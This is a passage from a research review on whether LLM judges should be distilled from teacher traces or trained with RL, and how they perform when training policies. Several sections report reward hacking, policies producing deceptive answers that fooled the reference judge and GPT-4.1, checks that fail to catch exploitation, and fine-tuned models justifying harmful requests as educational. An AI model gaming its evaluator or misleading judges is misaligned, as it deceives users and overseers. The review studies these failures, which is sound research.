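RM-R1 cites a broader claim about supervised fine-tuning (SFT), from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, as a reason to add RL. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then tested it under different rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead.

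| Performance under the new rules | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, success rate | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Navigation, accuracy per step | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |

The paper's title overstates the case against warm starts. Both branches began from a checkpoint that had already had some SFT, so the paper compares continuing SFT with switching to RL. When the team applied RL without SFT in the card game, every run failed because the base model wrote long, rambling responses from which no answer could be extracted. But RL also failed to restore performance under the new rules when it started from a checkpoint with too much SFT. These results favor a short warm start followed by RL, at least for a model that follows instructions poorly.

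Later papers trace much of SFT's failure to the training data. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse and suspected that the models were ignoring the instructions, which never changed during training. To test this, they gave the models new instructions but scored the answers by the old rules. The models usually did about as well as in ordinary training conditions, so they were still following the old rules. Varying the instructions during training fixed this. Adding reasoning traces also helped with harder versions of the tasks, and with both changes SFT matched or beat RL.

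This matters for judges because developers often collect all their traces with one prompt. A judge distilled that way may keep applying its usual criteria even when a developer asks for different ones, such as a strong preference for brevity. Standard benchmarks wouldn't reveal this if the developer ran them with the training prompt.

The length of training matters too. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 long mathematics traces. After one pass through the data, the model was better at mathematics but not consistently better at other tasks, and it was worse at following instructions. Over eight passes, performance on several other tasks dipped, recovered and then exceeded the starting level. When the number of updates was fixed, repetition was more useful than variety. Eight passes over 2,500 traces gave 59.9%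 on a graduate-level science test, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000.

RM-R1's students train on each trace once, in about 68 updates. If the same pattern holds for judges, distillation may stop while the student is still copying the surface of the teacher's reasoning. But RM-R1 starts from instruction-tuned models and follows distillation with RL, so the dip might be smaller or might not matter. Chu and colleagues' over-trained checkpoint suggests that simply adding more passes could be risky.

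Some of RL's apparent advantage may also come from training on more samples. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning. RL raised the average from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT did worse with one correct solution per problem, but came close to RL with about 39,000 correct solutions, the same number RL had used. The two methods were roughly equal when SFT also included about 98,000 incorrect attempts, which matched RL's total number of samples.

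RM-R1's comparison is much more uneven, with 8,700 traces against 448,000 RL samples, so its results can't show that RL generalizes better for a given amount of data. But matching the totals would be expensive because a developer would have to buy hundreds of thousands of traces.

Hou and colleagues also found that, with one solution per problem, solutions from a copy of the student that had already been through RL transferred better than solutions from Qwen3-14B, a stronger teacher. A mixture with 30% from Qwen3-14B worked best. Formatting may explain part of the difference. The student trained only on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where guessing would score higher, so the scoring program probably failed to extract most of its answers. That test alone would lower a 12-test average by almost 4 points relative to the RL model.

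The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar disagreement about using SFT before RL. Some studies find that SFT impairs the RL that follows, and one finds that it helps mainly when the base model is weak and can hurt when the model is already strong. If this also holds for judges, a distilled warm start should become less useful as instruction-tuned models improve.

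Ren and colleagues found that training on long reasoning traces made models less safe, a drawback that more training didn't remove. The trained models sometimes justified answering harmful requests in their reasoning, for example by concluding that the purpose was educational. Judging a refusal is a different skill from refusing a request, and RM-R1's distilled judge scored slightly higher than its RL-only judge on RewardBench's safety section. But RM-R1's traces included safety questions, while Ren and colleagues' traces covered only mathematics, so the concern applies more to judges built on checkpoints that learned to reason from mathematics and code.

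### A supervised start that RL didn't repair

The clearest case of lasting damage comes from medical image questions. In *Breaking Failure Cascades*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on about 13,000 questions from three datasets, with and without a supervised stage before RL. The supervised stage used reference explanations supplied with the questions. The RL stage used a variant of GRPO that penalizes early reasoning errors most heavily.

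| Training | Same three datasets | Five unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.81 | 25.61 |
| Supervised only | 29.84 | 24.89 |
| RL-only | 29.35 | 28.94 |
| Supervised, then RL | 34.15 | 25.05 |

Compared with RL alone, starting with supervised training raised scores by 4.8 points on the familiar datasets but lowered them by 3.9 on the unfamiliar ones, where the model finished slightly below its untrained score. RL improved the unfamiliar average by 3.3 points on its own but by only 0.2 after the supervised stage. Ordinary GRPO showed the same pattern. The drop was smaller for a Qwen2.5 model of similar size, which fell from 25.04 to 23.35 and stayed above its untrained score of 22.28.

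Almost all of the gain on familiar data came from PathVQA, a pathology dataset that supplies 79% of those test questions. Jung and colleagues think its answers most closely resemble the reference explanations. The model may have learned the dataset's way of answering more than pathology.

The medical experiment tested models that wrote free-form answers about images, so a dataset's preferred wording could affect their scores, while a judge only has to choose between two answers. The closest evidence from judges favors distillation, since DeepSeek-GRM's judging traces added 1.2 points across four benchmarks even with RL. The medical result is therefore only weak evidence that a distilled judge would fail on unfamiliar kinds of questions, though it is a good reason to test one on them.

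### Traces written to fit the answer

About a quarter of RM-R1's distillation traces have another possible flaw, because o3 was given the correct verdict before writing them. Suppose the first of two history answers is labeled better because the second gets a date wrong. A teacher given only the verdict could praise the first answer for its clarity and miss the error in the second. The trace would still reach the right verdict, but a student trained on it would learn to look for clarity.

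DeepSeek-GRM's ablation comes closest to testing what a student learns from traces written with a hint about the best answer. Removing these traces lowered the average score, though by less than removing those written without one, so hinted traces seem to have some value. But removing either kind also leaves less training data, so the result doesn't show whether the student learned good reasons from the hinted traces.

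In research on mathematics, flawed training examples have both helped and harmed models. The survey cites a finding that as few as ten examples with corrupted content can substantially improve reasoning, which suggests that students sometimes learn the form of a trace and ignore its errors. Incorrect attempts also helped in Hou and colleagues' work. But Ren and colleagues found that training on poor-quality mathematics solutions cut a 14B model's score on programming problems from 37.5% to 20.4%.

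A trace written to fit a label differs somewhat from all of these cases. An incorrect attempt at a problem is still a real attempt, and it may contain several good steps before the mistake. A trace written to justify a given label can end correctly without any real search for the answer.

The difficulty of the pairs could also matter. Hou and colleagues got better results on general reasoning when they left out problems the student never solved during RL, even though this removed about a third of the data. They suggest that learning from problems that are too hard for the student may hurt generalization. RM-R1's rewritten traces cover the pairs Claude got wrong, which are probably among the hardest for a much smaller student.

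A developer could check these traces by asking o3 to judge the same pairs several times without the label. If o3 often reaches the labeled verdict, the developer can use one of the new traces that reached it instead. If it never does, the label may be wrong, or the original justification may contain reasons that o3 wouldn't have found by itself.

### Favoring the teacher's family

A distilled judge might also prefer answers that sound like its teacher's. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a related bias, in which language models used as judges tend to favor models trained on their own outputs or on those of a closely related model. The judges were general-purpose models, so this result doesn't show that a small judge acquires the same bias by copying traces.

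RM-R1 reports accuracy by type of question, not by which model wrote each answer, so its results can't settle this. A direct test would be to train two judges from the same checkpoint on the same pairs, one with traces from Claude and the other with traces from an OpenAI model, and then have both compare answers written by the two teachers. If the Claude-trained judge chose Claude's answers 58% of the time and the other judge chose them 50% of the time, the 8-point gap would measure the teacher's influence, because any real advantage in Claude's answers would affect both judges equally. Repeating the test after RL would show how much of the gap RL removes.

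RL would remove a bias inherited from the teacher only if the preference labels contradicted it. If GPT-4 had labeled the pairs, RL could strengthen a preference for OpenAI's style, even in a judge that had never been trained on a teacher's traces. Leaving out distillation therefore isn't enough to make a judge independent of other models.

### Terms of use and open-weight teachers

Distillation also makes a developer dependent on whoever controls the teacher. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to develop competing models. It isn't obvious how these terms apply to a judge, which doesn't compete with a chatbot directly but may help to train one. A company that plans to sell such a chatbot would need legal advice before copying RM-R1's method. Google's researchers avoided this problem with TIR-Judge by using Gemini, their own company's model.

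Open-weight teachers remove much of the difficulty. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license and explicitly allows distillation, and Alibaba released Qwen3-14B under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 license. Developers still need to check the conditions of other open models. A developer can also keep a copy of an open teacher and generate more traces years later, whereas a company can change or retire a model it offers only through an online service.

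Using an open teacher may reduce quality only slightly. In RM-Distiller, students taught by Qwen3-14B averaged 80.2 on RewardBench, and those taught by GPT-4o averaged 79.5. Zhou and colleagues also tested the teachers directly as judges, and Qwen3-14B scored slightly higher, at 83.9 against 82.4. But the students were scalar reward models and GPT-4o is an older OpenAI model, so the results don't show that an open teacher would match Claude or o3 at writing judging traces.

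## Whether the choice matters when the judge trains another model

A judge's benchmark score can be a poor predictor of how useful the judge is for training other models. The answers in a benchmark are fixed, but a policy, the model being trained, changes its answers to get higher scores from the judge. Suppose a judge overrates one unusual kind of answer that appears in 0.1% of a benchmark's pairs. This flaw lowers the judge's benchmark score by at most 0.1 percentage points, but a policy can learn to write only that kind of answer. Researchers call this reward hacking: the judge's scores keep rising while the answers get worse.

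*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) shows that reward models' benchmark scores can be only weakly related to the performance of policies trained with them. On three benchmarks of personal preferences, the rank correlation between the two was 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37, where 1 would mean identical rankings. RM-R1's 0.6-point gain from distillation could therefore lead to a much larger improvement in the trained policy than its size suggests, or to no improvement.

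### From judges to finished policies

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared distilled and RL-only judges by training policies with each. Throughout the experiment, they used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as a stand-in for human opinion and treated its scores as correct.

1. The reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, reasons about one answer at a time and scores it from 0 to 9. This gives about 164,000 training examples.
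2. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learn to predict the scores. Some copy the reference judge's reasoning traces and then train with GRPO, while others train with GRPO alone.
3. The finished judges train policies, also with GRPO, for up to 1,200 steps. The policies start from instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B.
4. The reference judge scores the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

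In the second step, a judge that predicts ŝ when the reference score is s earns the reward:

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

A malformed output earns −1, which is 2 less than a perfect prediction, while missing the score by three points lowers the reward by only 0.11. GRPO on this reward should therefore fix formatting first, and it did. After distillation, 5 to 10% of the judges' outputs were malformed, for example because they repeated themselves or never stopped. GRPO cut this to under 1%, and Liu and colleagues found that most of its benefit came from this change. The roles were the reverse of those at Xiaohongshu, where the warm start had taught the format and RL had supplied most of the accuracy.

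The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the reference judge on 738 test examples, measured by Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100. A score of 100 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The last column describes how the reference judge rated the policies.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies under the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, RL-only | 85.10 | Reward hacking |
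| 4B, distilled, then RL | 85.94 | High scores |
| 8B, RL-only | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, distilled, then RL | 89.34 | High scores |
| 14B, scores without reasoning | 87.82 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, scores without reasoning, given rubrics | 89.72 | Reward hacking |

The policies trained with RL-only judges earned high scores from those judges but not from the reference judge. The policies trained with distilled judges eventually earned high scores from both their own judges and the reference judge. Their scores from the reference judge rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

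Agreement doesn't explain why some judges trained successful policies and others didn't. Two judges with 4 billion parameters differed by less than a point in agreement, but the policies trained with one succeeded and those trained with the other failed. The 14B judge that used the reference judge's rubrics had the highest agreement, and its policies still failed.

### Two judges with the same agreement

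Liu and colleagues also distilled 8B judges from shorter traces, which gpt-oss-120b generated at lower reasoning effort. The judge distilled from medium-effort traces is exactly as accurate as the RL-only judge, so the two methods can be compared at equal accuracy.

| 8B judge | Agreement | Average tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled from low-effort traces | 79.88 | 43 |
| Distilled from medium-effort traces | 85.99 | 200 |
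| Distilled from high-effort traces | 89.34 | 982 |
| RL-only | 85.99 | Not reported |

According to the paper's charts, the medium-effort judge trained stronger policies than the low-effort judge, especially from Qwen2.5. Its policies were still weaker, on average, than the high-effort judge's. Liu and colleagues describe the RL-only judges' policies more harshly, saying they failed in much the same way as those trained by judges that don't reason. Distillation therefore seems to have helped even with agreement held equal, but the size of the benefit is unclear because the paper plots the two sets of policies separately and gives no average scores.

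Two judges can agree with the reference judge equally often and still make different mistakes. If a distilled judge reasons like the reference judge, it should make similar mistakes, and a policy that exploits them will then earn high scores from the reference judge too. An RL-only judge has learned its own way of reaching the same scores, so the reference judge is less likely to share its mistakes.

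The RL-only judges here started from Qwen3, so of the four recipes, theirs is RL from a reasoning checkpoint. The result is therefore evidence that general reasoning ability doesn't replace traces of good judging, at least when those traces come from the reference judge. Qwen3-4B with no training as a judge improved the policies only to a limited extent.

Distillation wasn't enough for very small judges. Policies trained by a 1.7B reasoning judge reached higher peak performance than those trained by a 1.7B judge without reasoning, but they also got worse as training went on.

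### High scores for deceptive answers

The policies with high reference scores had not become better assistants. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained by the distilled 4B judge and found that it consistently misled the judge instead of doing what users asked. The reference judge's prompt already contained a warning about manipulative answers. They rewrote the prompt several times and added rules against this behavior, but the reference judge still gave the answers high scores.

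The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, the same 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, compared with 89.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 92.4% for OpenAI's o3. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts.

A second Llama policy scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, again with deceptive answers. Its judge, an 8B model distilled in the same way, compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. The policies that started from Qwen models didn't reach the same level on Arena-Hard.

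Both kinds of judge ended up rewarding bad answers, but the reference judge detected this only in the RL-only judges. Distillation made the smaller judge a closer copy of the reference judge, apparently including its weaknesses.

GPT-4.1's failure complicates this explanation because it shows that some of these weaknesses are common among strong models and need not come from a shared teacher. The RL-only judges may have had the same weaknesses, along with simpler ones that the policies found first.

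A distilled judge's failure could be more dangerous for a developer than an RL-only judge's. Suppose a company distils its judge from a strong model and uses the same model to check on the policy. If the policy is exploiting the judge, the checks may show it improving, whereas with an RL-only judge they would show falling scores and the company could go back to an earlier checkpoint. A person reading a few dozen answers would see the problem at once, but the company has to think of doing this while its scores look good.

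### When the teacher is also the examiner

In this experiment, the same model supplied the labels, taught the distilled judges and graded the policies. Distillation therefore gave the judges direct access to that model's reasoning. Liu and colleagues consider this access essential to the result.

A developer who wants to satisfy people can't get the same access to their reasoning. A human preference label records which answer someone chose but usually not why, and a teacher model can only guess at the reasons. If people did the grading, a distilled judge would learn from a teacher that only partly resembles them, so its advantage over a judge trained only with RL would probably be smaller. The experiment also has something in common with preference leakage, since the teacher's preferences affect both the judge and the final grades.

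The team could help separate the two effects by keeping gpt-oss-120b as the examiner and distilling the judges from a different strong model. If the resulting policies still earned high reference scores, that would show that copying good reasoning is useful in general. If they failed like the RL-only policies, that would show that the benefit came from copying the examiner.

### An examiner that doesn't reason

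Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, ran a similar experiment on creative writing and got a result that at first seems to contradict Liu and colleagues'. Their examiner is a Qwen3-32B model they fine-tuned on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. It judges without reasoning and agrees with the votes on 79% of new pairs.

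Smaller Qwen3 judges learned from the examiner's labels in two ways. One group was trained with supervised fine-tuning to output only a verdict, and the other was trained with GRPO alone to reason before giving its verdict. Each judge was then used to train policies with a form of DPO in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and the judge picks the better story in each pair.

The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained by the bare-verdict judge reached a higher peak rating from the examiner. The average lead was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of head-to-head matchups.

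One run with a reasoning judge resembles what Liu and colleagues saw with RL-only judges. Between steps 320 and 460, a 4B policy's rating from its own 4B judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the examiner fell from 803 to 501. By step 460, a policy whose judge was the same model without any judge training had a slightly higher rating from the examiner, at 542.

Judges that don't reason did badly in Liu and colleagues' experiments but well in the creative writing experiments. Similarity to the examiner could explain both results. Liu and colleagues' examiner reasoned, and the judges that copied its reasoning did best. The creative writing examiner gave verdicts without reasoning, and the best judges were smaller models from the same family that had learned to do the same. Raychev and colleagues raise the related possibility that the judges that don't reason share preferences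 with the examiner that have little to do with good writing, but they haven't tested it.

Their check with a different examiner fits this explanation: a much larger Qwen3 model chose stories from the bare-verdict judges' policies over those from the other kind in 42 of 80 cases, too close to half to show an advantage. But the two experiments also differ in subject, training method and length. The creative-writing policies trained for only about 460 steps, while Liu and colleagues' policies needed 700 or more before their reference scores started to rise quickly.

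Raychev and colleagues also compared ways of training a 4B judge to reason.

| Training | Agreement with the examiner |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuning on its own correct traces | 60.7% |
| Distillation from Qwen3-32B's traces | 64.7% |
| GRPO | 83.2% |

Distillation alone did little here, whereas it provided most of the skill in Liu and colleagues' judges, probably because this examiner has no reasoning to copy. The teacher's traces could show only how another model reasons about stories. The comparison doesn't include distillation followed by GRPO, and the distilled judge wasn't used to train any policies, which leaves unknown whether a warm start would have prevented the later decline.

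They also found that a 4B judge trained a better policy after 250 steps of GRPO than after 300, even though its accuracy was lower at 250 steps (79.2% versus 82.3%). Researchers who compare only the most accurate checkpoint from each recipe could therefore pick the wrong recipe.

### Sound reasons and better policies

The quality of a judge's reasons may be a better guide than its accuracy to how well it trains another model. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges that score within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks: RRM-32B, which had RL from a reasoning checkpoint, and Qwen3-14B, which had no training as a judge. It used each to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse across mathematics, science, code and general requests, even as its reward kept rising.

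The team then measured how often a correct verdict came with reasons that missed the real difference between the answers. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and checked each judge's reasons against them. Its decisions closely matched human decisions on the 53 examples that people also checked.

| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Flawed reasons, HelpSteer3 | Flawed reasons, RewardBench 2 | Flawed reasons, PPE human votes |
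|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 36.7 | 62.4 |
| RM-R1 32B, reasoning start | 73.2 | 50.7 | 25.0 | 46.5 |
| RM-R1 32B, distilled judging traces | 75.1 | 32.9 | 18.3 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.1 | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3-14B after RL on verdicts | 75.5 | 46.9 | 29.0 | 45.7 |

The two RM-R1 judges differ by only 1.9 points in accuracy on HelpSteer3, but the one that learned from Claude's and o3's judging traces gave flawed reasons much less often. This is some of the best evidence that a distilled warm start adds something accuracy doesn't measure. However, the distilled judge also used a more detailed prompt, and a judge trained on large commercial models' traces may give reasons in terms that another such model recognizes. Lai and colleagues didn't train policies with either RM-R1 judge, so we don't know whether the distilled judge's better reasons would have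 led to better policies.

The judges used to train policies were built from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Some were trained with RL that rewarded only the verdict. Others were rewarded only if the verdict was right and the reasons matched the reference explanation. The table gives the policies' average scores over eight benchmarks. Before training, the policy scored 53.9.

| Training of the judge | 8B judge | 14B judge |
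|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| RL on verdicts | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| RL on verdicts and reasons | 59.7 | 61.7 |

RL on verdicts alone made almost no difference to the policies. It raised the 8B judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7 to 89.2, but the policy trained by that judge finished half a point below the one trained by the original model. Checking the judge's reasons as well added just over 2 points at both sizes. Liu and colleagues showed that policies can fool the model that grades Arena-Hard, but that can't explain all of this gain, because about half of it at 8B and a third at 14B came from tests with checkable answers.

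This experiment doesn't include a warm start on judging traces, but it suggests that a developer can use a teacher's explanations to check the judge's reasons throughout RL, instead of training the judge to imitate the teacher's words before RL.

Some of those explanations can come from people, since human preference data can include at least part of the annotators' reasoning. For the HelpSteer3 pairs, Gemini 3 Pro combined the annotators' comments into one explanation. For most of the training pairs, though, Gemini received only the correct verdict and generated an explanation of why it was right, much as o3 did for RM-R1.

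Across the judges used to train policies, a judge's accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the results of the policy it trained, depending on the benchmark. The share of pairs for which the judge gave both the right verdict and sound reasons had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with those results. These correlations come from only a handful of judges, and RRM's collapse may account for much of the difference.

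### Choosing among finished answers

A developer can also use a judge without training another model. In best-of-N selection, a model writes several answers and the judge picks one. This is an easier test because the model doesn't learn from the picks, so it can't learn to exploit the judge's errors.

Xu and colleagues tested only the Zero version of TIR-Judge this way, not the version distilled from Gemini. They leave policy training to future work. They compared TIR-Judge-Zero with RRM-7B, which was trained with RL from a reasoning checkpoint. Two to four models wrote the answers to each benchmark, and the table combines the results for those models.

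| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BigCodeBench (programming) | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 45.8% | 43.3% | 32.3% | 80.5% |
| Majority vote | 52.5% | 48.3% | 35.8% | 82.5% |
| RRM-7B | 56.7% | 55.0% | 38.9% | 82.3% |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | 63.3% | 60.0% | 42.8% | 87.0% |

TIR-Judge-Zero leads RRM-7B by 4 to 7 points on every benchmark, but it can run code, which RRM-7B can't. Running code is a large advantage when the task is to check a program or count words, so the result is weak evidence about which starting point is better.

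The whole lead on AIME comes from answers written by the two weaker models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen2.5-32B. Both judges picked the same number of correct answers for the two models that already reasoned at length.
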